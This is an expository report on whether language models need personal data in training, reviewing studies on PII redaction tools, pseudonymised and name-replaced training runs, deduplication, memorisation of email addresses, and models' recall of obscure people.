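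Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, show how much the result depends on technical choices. They studied recommender systems, which suggest films or songs based on what a person has watched or played. They tested two recommendation methods, EASE and ItemKNN, on three public datasets with between about 161,000 and 571,000 users each. For each test user, they searched for the smallest part of the person's history that kept the recommendations at a set share of their original quality.

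One procedure starts with the full history and repeatedly deletes the item whose removal lowers quality the least, until any further deletion would push quality below the limit. The table shows the share of the data left by the best of the procedures compared in detail.

| Dataset | Method | Kept if no loss is allowed | Kept if a 2% loss is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | EASE | 98.5% | 49.3% |
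| Netflix | ItemKNN | 92.5% | 27.0% |
| MovieLens | EASE | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| MovieLens | ItemKNN | 99.9% | 15.5% |
| Million Song | EASE | 97.8% | 67.3% |
| Million Song | ItemKNN | 88.2% | 49.1% |

Almost all the data is necessary if no loss in recommendation quality is acceptable, but between a third and five sixths of it is surplus if a 2% loss is acceptable. The share needed also varies between users. When a 1% loss was acceptable, EASE needed about 78% of the history of Netflix users with fewer than 88 films, but only 46% for those with 352 to 440.

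The choice of method also affects how much data a company needs. On Netflix data, EASE scored 0.382 on a standard measure of ranking quality with full histories, and ItemKNN scored 0.324. With half the data removed, EASE still scored 0.375. A company using ItemKNN could truthfully say that its results get worse with less data, even though EASE gets better results from half as much. An assessment of necessity would miss this if it took the company's existing system for granted.

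Leysen and colleagues studied only the data that a finished system uses to make recommendations, and they expect training data to need a different approach. Their search took around 6,300 trial recommendations per user for EASE on the Netflix data, each needing little computation. A similar search over a language model's training text would require a new training run for each trial. The percentages therefore aren't evidence about names in web text. However, the result would depend on the chosen threshold for any system whose quality declines gradually as data is removed.

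A further complication for language models is that "less data" can mean different things. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*, a survey by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, distinguishes removing whole examples from removing information within each example. Dropping half of a set of forum pages is the first kind, and scrubbing phone numbers from all of them is the second. Dropping pages leaves the people on the remaining pages as exposed as before. The survey also found no agreed way to measure either the usefulness or the privacy of reduced data. It notes that "limited to what is necessary" is hard to apply when a developer can always get slightly better accuracy by removing less.

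Taken too far, this argument would let developers decide what is necessary by choosing an ambitious purpose and a strict measure of quality. To prevent this, the Board would have developers state their purpose in some detail, including the type of model and its expected functions. This works quite well for a narrow product. A developer of a tool that summarises contracts, for example, would struggle to explain why it needs personal blogs. Some narrow purposes require personal data. The Board gives the example of correcting bias, provided that the developer names this purpose explicitly and that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

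It works much less well for general-purpose models. The 2026 draft recommends that their developers state the model's objective, such as whether it is commercial or for research, even if they haven't decided on its precise use. But almost any text could help with a "commercial" model. The pending change to the GDPR wouldn't necessarily help, because confirming legitimate interest as a legal ground doesn't settle what is necessary for that interest.

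### Whether a list of alternatives proves anything

Developers can fairly object that regulators have listed alternatives without showing that they work. In its passages on necessity and minimisation, the EDPB cites court rulings and earlier guidance but no measurements of model quality. It also words its suggestions cautiously, asking developers to "consider" synthetic data and writing that pseudonymised or synthetic data "may" be a less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. These alternatives still need testing, and the list is not evidence that a model trained on placeholders is as good as one trained on names.

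But the GDPR requires developers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so if nobody has compared the alternatives, that weakens the developer's case more than the regulator's. The objection is also much stronger for some items on the list than for others. Dropping phone numbers should barely affect a model, but replacing all real writing with synthetic text could plausibly change it a great deal, and it would be unreasonable to demand that without evidence.

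The Board's test is ambiguous, and the evidence a developer needs depends on how it is interpreted. If an alternative must match the original exactly, developers will usually win, since with enough testing almost any removal of data will show a small loss. If it only has to perform adequately, they would have to show that the model gets worse at something its users need. Matched runs could measure the loss in either case, but regulators or courts would still have to decide how much loss is too much.

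### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much model quality a developer should give up to protect people who never agreed to have their data used. But developers, critics of bulk collection, and those who want to decide the purpose first also disagree or are unsure about several questions that evidence could help answer.

- Do identifiers teach a model anything general? If a model learns grammar, reasoning and how to keep track of people equally well from consistent stand-ins, developers have little reason to keep the originals. But real names might carry useful hints about language, region or period. In that case, removing them would also hurt performance on tasks that have nothing to do with particular people.
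- Does recalling facts about people count as a capability? Researchers can measure how much closed-book recall a model loses, but whether the loss matters depends on the purpose and on whether the model can look facts up. For facts about private people, forgetting is arguably an improvement.
- What does formal protection cost? Feldman's theory predicts that differential privacy will reduce accuracy on rare cases, but not by how much for a language model. Staab and colleagues add that a developer needs more data to reach the same quality with this protection. The most rigorous safeguard could therefore increase the amount of personal data that developers collect.
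- Do pseudonymised and synthetic texts work as substitutes, and for which tasks? The critics' case is much stronger if they do. A substitute might be good enough for summarising documents and still fail to teach a model how people in one region talk to each other, which was the ability at issue in Cologne.
- Who can check the answers? A developer has the corpus and the computing power to compare models trained with and without the data, and it also has an interest in the result. If it can choose the quality measure after seeing the scores, it can probably find one on which the personal data looks necessary.

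## What it costs to delete identifiers and duplicates from pretraining text

Deleting contact details and repeated passages requires less of developers than the other alternatives regulators suggest. Some developers of open models already do both. Contact details make up very little of a corpus, so if a model gets worse without them, either it was learning something useful from them or the software damaged other text by mistake.

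### How software finds identifiers

Most developers who remove identifiers from a pretraining corpus use regular expressions, or regexes, which describe the shape of a piece of text. A simple regex for email addresses looks for a run of letters and digits, an @ sign and a domain such as example.org. Regexes are fast, and it is easy to see why one matched, but they match anything with the right shape. Subramani and colleagues give the example of 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store. A search for American phone numbers picks it up because it has ten digits and starts with 214, a Dallas area code. The researchers set out to improve detectors that were wrong about almost every phone number they flagged, and reduced such errors by discarding numbers with impossible area codes and dummies such as 123-456-7890.

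Regexes also need different patterns for each country because, as Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRvL*, British phone numbers look completely different from American ones.

Names have no fixed format, so developers find them with a name recogniser, a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. It must infer from the surrounding words whether "Jordan" is a person or a country. Garza and colleagues found that a recogniser trained on English did poorly on Spanish.

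Presidio, the Microsoft tool that flagged so many doubtful names in CommonPool, combines both methods. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), it uses patterns to find things like card numbers and a general language-processing model to find names, and gives each hit a confidence score. The user sets the minimum score. A lower minimum catches more names but also removes more ordinary words. The scores are rules of thumb, not real probabilities, so the user has to find a sensible minimum by trial.

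Testers measure these tools by recall, the share of real identifiers that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its hits that are real identifiers. Low recall leaves people's identifiers in the text, but low precision is the greater threat to capability because the tool deletes text that identifies no one.

### Error rates in recent tests

Tests from 2026 give very different results for the same tool. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested redaction on 100 documents containing 900 personal values. Regexes combined with a list of the people the documents were about found 800. The 100 they missed were names of people given as references, such as "Greta Fontaine", who were not on the list. Presidio found all 900, but it needed a list of exceptions to stop it masking "pallet jack".

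*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, compared four detectors on 1,773 documents the auditors had marked by hand. Presidio found 97% of those containing a US Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's commercial service 70%. The auditors were looking for eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the detectors could find, so they annotated the documents themselves instead of using automated detection.

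Presidio did far worse on two benchmarks with harder text or stricter scoring. *REDACT* (2026) covers several languages and sorts personal information by sensitivity. *PIIBench* (2026) combines several older datasets and counts a hit only if the tool marks exactly the right characters and names the right type.

| Test | What Presidio had to find | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| *Redacting Personal Data* | Names, addresses and contact details in 100 documents | 100% |
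| *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* | Documents with a Social Security number | 97% |
| *PIIBench* | Many types, with exact boundaries and type | 12.7% |
| *REDACT* | The most sensitive items | 7% |

The *PIIBench* figure overstates the privacy problem, because a scrubber that deletes one character too many still hides the name. The *REDACT* figure is more worrying. Presidio caught only 2% of partly written identifiers and 7% of disguised ones, while two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found about three quarters of the most sensitive items.

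Errors also differ by type of identifier. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address in two datasets with no false hits, but it often missed locations and masked many dates, names and web links that were not personal. Newer specialised models also have trouble with precision. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which compares its own model with rivals, reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 64% to 67% on legal and medical text, but only about a quarter of its hits were correct.

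Some of the disagreement is about what counts as sensitive. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, asked 85 people to redact documents. Participants hid 89.4% of the details the team had labelled as always sensitive, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some people hid nearly all of the context-dependent details and others hardly any. No tool could match all of them, and a reported recall of 95% depends partly on which details someone chose to label as sensitive.

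Subramani and colleagues write that tools like Presidio are "infeasibly slow" for pretraining corpora. In *Redacting Personal Data*, a regex typically took 0.2 milliseconds per document and Presidio took about 38. If web pages took as long as those documents, one machine would need about five days to run regexes over the 2.17 billion pages of the latest Common Crawl release, and more than two and a half years to run Presidio. But a thousand machines could run Presidio over the same pages in a day. For a large developer, the obstacle is probably expense, which is a weaker justification than impossibility under a necessity test. Developers of published pretraining corpora mostly use regexes for a few kinds of contact detail and leave names in place.

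### The matched run in KLUE

The most direct evidence on how much that treatment reduces capability comes from *KLUE* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), a set of Korean language tests with models trained to go with it. The researchers used regexes to find 16 types of identifier, including phone numbers, street addresses, bank accounts and web links, and replaced them with invented ones of the same format. This changed 1.2% of their 62-gigabyte corpus. The 16 types did not include names.

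To see how the replacement affected performance, they trained the same model twice on an 18-gigabyte part of the corpus, once on the original text and once on the pseudonymised text. They then fine-tuned both versions for each test.

| Task | Original text | Pseudonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news headlines by topic | 83.40 | 83.39 |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 84.70 | 82.85 |
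| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.60 | 78.50 |
| Naming the relation between two people or things | 65.25 | 62.79 |
| Finding names, places and dates | 84.84 | 84.99 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 62.13 | 62.88 |
| Tracking what a customer wants in a dialogue | 47.14 | 46.21 |

Park and colleagues call the drop "quite minimal" and conclude that privacy and language ability do not conflict. That is fair for most of the tasks, but a loss of three points on sentence inference is not trivial. The test has about 3,000 questions, so the second model got about 93 more wrong, which is more than chance variation in the questions would usually produce. But the team reports only one pretraining run on each version of the text, so part of the gap may come from random differences between runs.

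Real phone numbers seem unlikely to help a model judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the loss is real, the replacement method is a more likely cause. Regexes may have overwritten some numbers that were not identifiers, and the invented values could also mislead the model. One of the team's sample addresses puts Seongnam in North Gyeongsang, but the city is in a different province. A better tool might avoid some of the loss. More text also helped. A model of the same size scored 84.83 on inference when trained on the whole pseudonymised corpus, higher than either model in the comparison.

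KLUE's result is weak evidence about today's systems because the model had 110 million parameters, was trained to fill in missing words rather than generate text, and was not tested on recalling facts from memory. But no developer seems to have published the same comparison for a large generative model. Later controlled experiments mostly test other changes, either replacing every name or protecting the records used in fine-tuning.

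### Open models trained on redacted text

Two projects from 2025 released capable models and fully described how they cleaned the training text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, patents, court decisions and computer code. They used regexes to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with labels. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma on this corpus, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

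The model trained on one trillion tokens beat others of the same size and training budget, such as Llama 1 and MPT-7B, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was especially good at code and at school and university knowledge, but weak on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The longer-trained model was competitive with Llama 2 and other models with the same training budget. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, outscored both models on most tests.

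The weakness in common sense may be related to personal data. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobby pages and sports pages, which the Common Pile largely lacks. Identifiable people wrote much of that text. But the team left those pages out for copyright reasons, which also removed everything they explain about subjects such as cooking or bicycle repair. A model might learn just as much from blogs whose authors are unknown.

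The Swiss model Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the developers used regexes to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with labels. They exempted mathematics and code, where such patterns produce too many false matches. They also removed pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, which reduced their English text by about 8% and the rest by 4%.

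| Model | General language understanding (%) | Factual knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The scores are averages over several benchmarks, taken before any fine-tuning. The small Apertus is competitive, while the large one is about 8 points behind Llama and 14 behind Qwen on factual knowledge. Redaction is a poor explanation for this gap, since both Apertus models learned from the same redacted text. The developers suspect they set the larger model's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to its parameters, too low.

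Comma and Apertus show that a developer can remove contact details from pretraining text and still get a good model for its size. They can't show how much the removal reduced capability, because nobody trained a matched version of either model with the contact details left in, and some of the models used for comparison were also trained on redacted text. Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma with an OLMo model, for example, and Subramani and colleagues mention that Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, was filtered for personal identifiers. If redaction made both models slightly worse, the comparison would not reveal it.

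Both corpora also contain personal data. The Common Pile includes millions of pages of court decisions, posts from question-and-answer forums, and the Ubuntu software community's chat logs going back to 2004.

### Models trained on text about the dead

The GDPR covers only living people, so a developer could leave out nearly all personal data in the legal sense by training on very old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, training the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text from before 1931. A few of the people in Talkie's corpus may still be alive, since someone born in 1930 would be 96 in 2026,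 but hardly anyone in TypewriterLM's corpus could be.

Luo and colleagues compared both with two models trained on modern text. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC easy (%) | ARC hard (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
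| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie beats GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 model, on all three tests, so a model can acquire a fair amount of general ability from text in which almost everyone mentioned is dead. Talkie is still far behind modern models such as Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third of its parameters.

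Personal data may explain little of that gap. The old corpora are tiny by current standards. They come from scanned pages, so they contain misread words, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's makers avoided the newest text-recognition software because it can insert present-day facts into old documents. The benchmarks use modern language and assume modern knowledge. Some later information also leaked into the corpora. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the US president of 1936.

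Talkie's makers trained a modern counterpart for controlled comparisons. Their model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, says it has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation, so size and computing power cannot explain differences between the two. But the modern model's text covers antibiotics, television and computer programming as well as living people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of including living people.

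The old text also contains a lot about real people. TypewriterLM's corpus includes trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and debates in Parliament. These contain names, quarrels and misfortunes that would be personal data if they were recent. The historical models are therefore tentative evidence that a model can learn general skills without text about living people, but they don't show that it can do without text about real people altogether.

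### Removing duplicates

Web text repeats itself. Sites copy each other's articles, and the same legal notice or product description can appear thousands of times. Deduplication removes the extra copies, usually in stages:

1. The software computes a short fingerprint of every document and deletes all but one of those with the same fingerprint. This catches exact copies.
2. It cuts each remaining document into overlapping runs of, say, 20 words or word pieces: the first to the twentieth, the second to the twenty-first, and so on.
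3. It treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than a set proportion of these runs, and keeps only one. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues set the limit at 90%.

The limit matters most for short texts. A 120-word notice has 101 runs of 20 words. If another site copies it and changes one word in the middle, 20 of those runs change, so the two versions share 81 of 101, or about 80%, and both stay in the corpus. A 1,000-word page could have four such changes, spaced well apart, and still count as a duplicate.

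The main evidence that deduplication reduces memorisation dates from 2022. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation by a factor of about ten. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from ten copies to a hundred adds about as much as going from one to ten. According to *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025), Lee and colleagues' models did better on later tasks after deduplication, and a separate 2022 study by Tirumala and colleagues found less memorisation with no loss of capability. The gain in quality makes sense because a model trained on a fixed number of tokens sees more new material when fewer of them are repeats. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, calls deduplication standard practice.

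More recent work has focused on copies that simple matching misses. *Merlin* also cites a 2024 result that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should count a near-copy of a training text as training data, since the model has in effect seen the content. By that reasoning, a developer has not removed someone's text if they delete one page at that person's request but keep a lightly edited copy from another site.

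Texts can also have the same meaning without sharing their wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that such texts had increasingly similar effects on training as models became more capable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examined Python code written by OLMo-3-32B, an open model. Functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had on average 4.8 near-copies in the training text, against 0.2 for a comparison group. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced in different words had few textual copies but about 83 equivalents in meaning, against 14. The paper concludes that matching text alone is not enough.

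The deduplication results don't settle whether models need personal data. Suppose a hundred sites copied Dorota Finch's bakery notice. Deduplication deletes 99 copies and leaves one, with her illness and phone number intact. The corpus still contains everyone it did before, so equal performance after deduplication doesn't show that a model could do without data about any of them. The result also fits Feldman's theory of rare examples, which concerns the value of the first copy rather than the hundredth. Deduplication matters legally because it lowers the risk to people with no apparent loss in model quality, so a developer who skips it will struggle to argue that its interests outweigh theirs.

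### Removing some people's details can expose others

Even perfect deduplication would leave some risk, because models sometimes memorise details that appear only once. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this with email addresses. They inserted real addresses from the published archive of Enron, a collapsed US energy company, into a set of Wikipedia articles, using each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then had the model continue 25,000 short snippets of web text and checked whether its output contained addresses from the training data.

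Next they imitated a developer who honours requests for deletion. They removed the addresses the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The new model no longer produced those addresses, but it produced other people's. They repeated the procedure, and the same snippets stopped producing addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

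Borkar and colleagues also retrained five models with nothing removed. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more addresses, so chance doesn't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had been close to memorised from the start, so a small change in the training data was enough to reveal them.

Despite the ripple effect, large-scale removal seems to protect even the people whose details the software misses. In another experiment, the team varied how many addresses they put into the training data. They could extract 57 addresses when half were included and 283 when all were. The addresses that had been there from the beginning also became easier to extract, in one case more than seven times as easy. The ripple effect is mainly a problem when details are deleted one request at a time, so that most of the data stays and the risk moves to somebody else.

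Later training can also make a model reproduce data it saw earlier. Some addresses that could not be extracted at first became extractable after the model trained on more text with overlapping fragments, such as another address with the same first name. When the team removed the overlapping text, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' records could therefore expose people it has never dealt with, whose data was in the original training text.

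Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses and only fine-tuning, and did not measure whether the models got worse at anything else. The practical lesson for a developer that retrains after a deletion request is to test whether the new model outputs anyone's details, including those of people who never asked for deletion.

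## What happens when every name is replaced before training

Replacing every name in a corpus goes much further than deleting phone numbers, which leaves a great many stories about named people. *Knowledgeless Language Models*, published in July 2026, comes closer than any other published experiment to measuring how much capability is lost when names are replaced. It compared the abilities of paired small language models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with labels in place of names. The aim was to build models that answer from the documents they are given instead of from half-remembered facts, not to protect privacy, so the loss of factual knowledge was intended.

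### How the researchers replaced the names

The researchers found the names with a recogniser from Flair, an open software toolkit. It sorts what it finds into 18 types, and they replaced the 11 that are names: people, organisations, cities and countries, other places, buildings, nationalities and religious or political groups, products, events, works of art, laws and languages. They kept dates, amounts and other numbers because text without them would be hard to follow. The recogniser has no type for email addresses or phone numbers, so a developer who wanted to protect people would have to remove those separately.

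Each name became a typed label such as PERSON184. A label meant nothing outside its own document, so a model could work out who did what within one article but couldn't connect facts about a person across several. The software didn't try to match different names for the same person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" would usually get different labels. It also left pronouns and descriptions unchanged. The researchers' example is a sentence about the 44th president's birth on an island, which identifies Obama without naming him.

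They checked 50 randomly chosen documents by hand and estimated that the recogniser had caught about 87% of the names. They think the misses do little harm, because the software tends to miss rare names, which carry little of the knowledge that tests cover. That is reasonable for their purpose but a problem for privacy, because rare names mostly belong to private people, whom this recogniser would protect less well than public figures.

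The team trained the matched pairs in five sizes, from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter pair on 10 billion and then 20 billion tokens of mixed web pages, books and other text. Because these corpora are tiny, they fine-tuned every model on practice questions for each benchmark before testing it. For the models trained without names, they replaced names with labels in both the practice and test questions, then put the real names back into the answers.

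### Recall collapsed and reading improved

The table shows the pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens. LAMA tests knowledge of simple facts, such as where somebody was born, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Task | Ordinary text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |
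| Natural Questions (real search queries), passage supplied | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench (spotting made-up answers) | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| PIQA (how physical objects behave) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The same pattern appeared at every model size. On closed-book LAMA, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% when trained with names and 3.8% when trained without them. On the tasks that supplied the relevant text or tested common sense, the model trained without names scored higher in all 56 comparisons in the main results, though once by only a tenth of a point. On SuperGLUE, a set of general language tests, the billion-parameter model averaged 65.8 without names and 64.4 with them. The model without names did worse on two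 of the seven tests, most clearly on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The researchers also ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which a search program fetched five Wikipedia passages that might not contain the answer. In the 10-billion-token pair, replacing names raised accuracy from 35.7% to 44.9% on Natural Questions and from 52.8% to 63.4% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The models without names also declined to answer more often, which is sensible when the passages don't help. When the models could decide whether to search, the one without names searched for 56% of the Natural Questions and the one with names for 41%. The share of unsupported answers was 13.2% for the model without names and 21.5% for the model with them.

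The model trained with names replaced also had confidence that matched its accuracy more closely. In the 20-billion-token pair, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect, was 0.076 for this model and 0.104 for the ordinary one.

### Replacing only some of the names

The team also tried replacing only part of what the recogniser found. An appendix gives the average results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the smallest corpus.

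| Share of detected names replaced | Closed-book recall (%) | Factual questions, text supplied | Commonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 | 55.6 |
| Half | 20.9 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Three quarters | 9.0 | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| All | 2.9 | 48.1 | 60.8 |

Replacing half of the names reduced recall by nearly two fifths and barely improved reading. When the software is set to replace every name, recall vanishes even though the software misses about 13% of names. This may be because a fact such as Dante's birthplace links two names, and a sentence teaches it only if both names survive. If the software missed names independently, both would survive in fewer than 2% of such sentences.

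The researchers then tested whether any change to the text would have the same effect. Hiding random words at the same rate left closed-book recall at 28.7% and barely changed reading scores. Swapping each name for a random real one of the same type raised the Natural Questions score from 35.7% to 38.1%, far less than replacing names with labels did. The random swaps made it unclear who was who, so this result doesn't show how well consistent invented names would work.

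Further training on text without names lowered closed-book recall only from 34.1% to 28.5% in a model that had already trained on names. Most of the knowledge stayed, so this is a poor way to remove it from an existing model.

### Limits of the experiment

The team replaced far more than people's names, so the drop on LAMA reflects missing facts about places and organisations as well as people. A developer who replaced only people's names to protect them would probably lose less recall. The team did not test this, so it is unclear whether the gains in reading would remain.

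The test procedure makes both halves of the result harder to interpret. Names were replaced in the test questions too, so a closed-book question about Dante's birthplace became a question about a numbered PERSON, which nobody could answer. Some of the drop in recall was therefore inevitable. However, the appendix lists the same 2.9% recall for a test that kept real names in the questions, which suggests that the model really did lack the facts, though other figures in that row come from a different mix of tasks.

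In the reading tests, the labels may have helped directly by marking which words were names and whether each was a person or a place, so a question about a city left only a few candidates. The ordinary model did not have these labels. When the team left the real names in at test time, the FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, which is still higher than any ordinary model's score in the main results. The team reported no such check for SQuAD or Natural Questions. The gains in common sense are harder to explain this way, because a question about how to show that you agree with someone contains no names to label.

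The CommonsenseQA scores are inconsistent, at about 70% in the check with real names but no higher than 48.3% for any model in the main results. There were no repeated runs, so it's impossible to tell how much of any single gap is due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain why the same side came out ahead 56 times, but a flaw in the shared set-up could.

The largest uncertainty is scale. Twenty billion tokens is about 1/750 of Apertus's training data, and the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model answered only half of the SQuAD questions correctly when given the passage. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same design as the billion-parameter pair but had far more training, averaged 68.5 on SuperGLUE, so more training helped more than removing names did.

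A small model has little room for facts, and one trained with names replaced may read better simply because it uses none of that room for names. A large model might have room for both names and reading skill, in which case the gain would shrink. The loss of recall would probably grow, since large models have more facts to lose. The researchers leave open whether the effects persist at trillions of tokens.

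Even with these doubts, the experiment counts against the idea that reading and reasoning depend on real people's names. If they did, the models trained without real names should have done worse in at least one of those 56 comparisons. Replacing the names did hurt recall, as we would expect from Feldman's theory of rare examples, so the next question is how much a model remembers about people.

### How well models remember obscure people

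Models remember a fact better the more often it appears in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer of a quiz question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right with ten such documents and more than 55% with ten thousand. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

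To test for cause and effect, the team then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English web pages, and trained it again after deleting every document relevant to a set of quiz questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with only a few, because the first model couldn't answer those either. For a model of that size, then, deleting the only page that mentions a private person has almost no effect on recall, since the model would hardly have learned what the page says about them.

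Larger models reach further into the tail. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model with 405 billion parameters should score about 0.81 on a topic with 1.2 million works and about 0.35 on one with 32 works. Having a hundred times as many works on a topic improves the score about as much as using a model four times as large.

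The formula explains about 60% of the variation, so it's a rough guide. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, directly tested what models know about people. Li asked models for the research field of each of 345 computer scientists and one verifiable detail about them, such as a paper or an employer. The table shows how often 140 models recognised these scientists.

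| Citations to the researcher's work | Researchers | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Even the obscure researchers in this sample have published papers under their own names, so most private people are presumably even harder to recognise. Citations explain only part of the pattern. Researchers behind a very popular piece of software did much better than expected from their citations. Those with common East Asian names did about half as well as those with unusual ones, probably because models mix them up with namesakes.

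Li also compared models of different ages. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones on these questions, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, rose by about two points a month. Reasoning has therefore improved without a matching gain in stored facts, which fits the difference between reading and recall in the experiment with labels.

Other recent work is consistent with this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared in the corpus strongly predicted whether the open OLMo model could recall it, across many languages. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts with several accepted answers. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5.48% of the time on average, while the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.38% of the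 time.

Models that fail to answer questions about rare facts may still have learned them. In a newer study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) found that frontier models have stored nearly all facts but often fail to recall them. If that holds for private people, a model that can't answer one question about Dorota Finch may still contain her details and give them in response to another. Li's results suggest a limit, though, because letting models reason for longer helped with moderately obscure facts but made no difference to the most obscure ones.

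### Whether search can supply facts about people

A model that learned no facts about people in training can still use text about them in its prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the paragraph containing the answer, accuracy on rare facts rose so much that it exceeded accuracy on common ones. The gains were smaller, but still largest for rare facts, when an ordinary search program chose the paragraphs. Search programs find well-documented subjects more easily, so part of the disadvantage on rare facts remains.

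The best figures on factual errors about people come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and earlier models on FActScore, which checks the claims in model-written biographies. Error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models without web access, and from 1.0% to 5.7% across five of the same models with it. FActScore uses people with Wikipedia pages, so it is weak evidence about anyone less documented.

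Search isn't a complete fix. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on questions about law, medicine, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in about 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it. Later models may well do better. Models that use search can also be inconsistent about which people they name. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied models that answer from search results and found that, after a model had named a person once, that person came up again in a median of only 5% of repeat calls with the same prompt.

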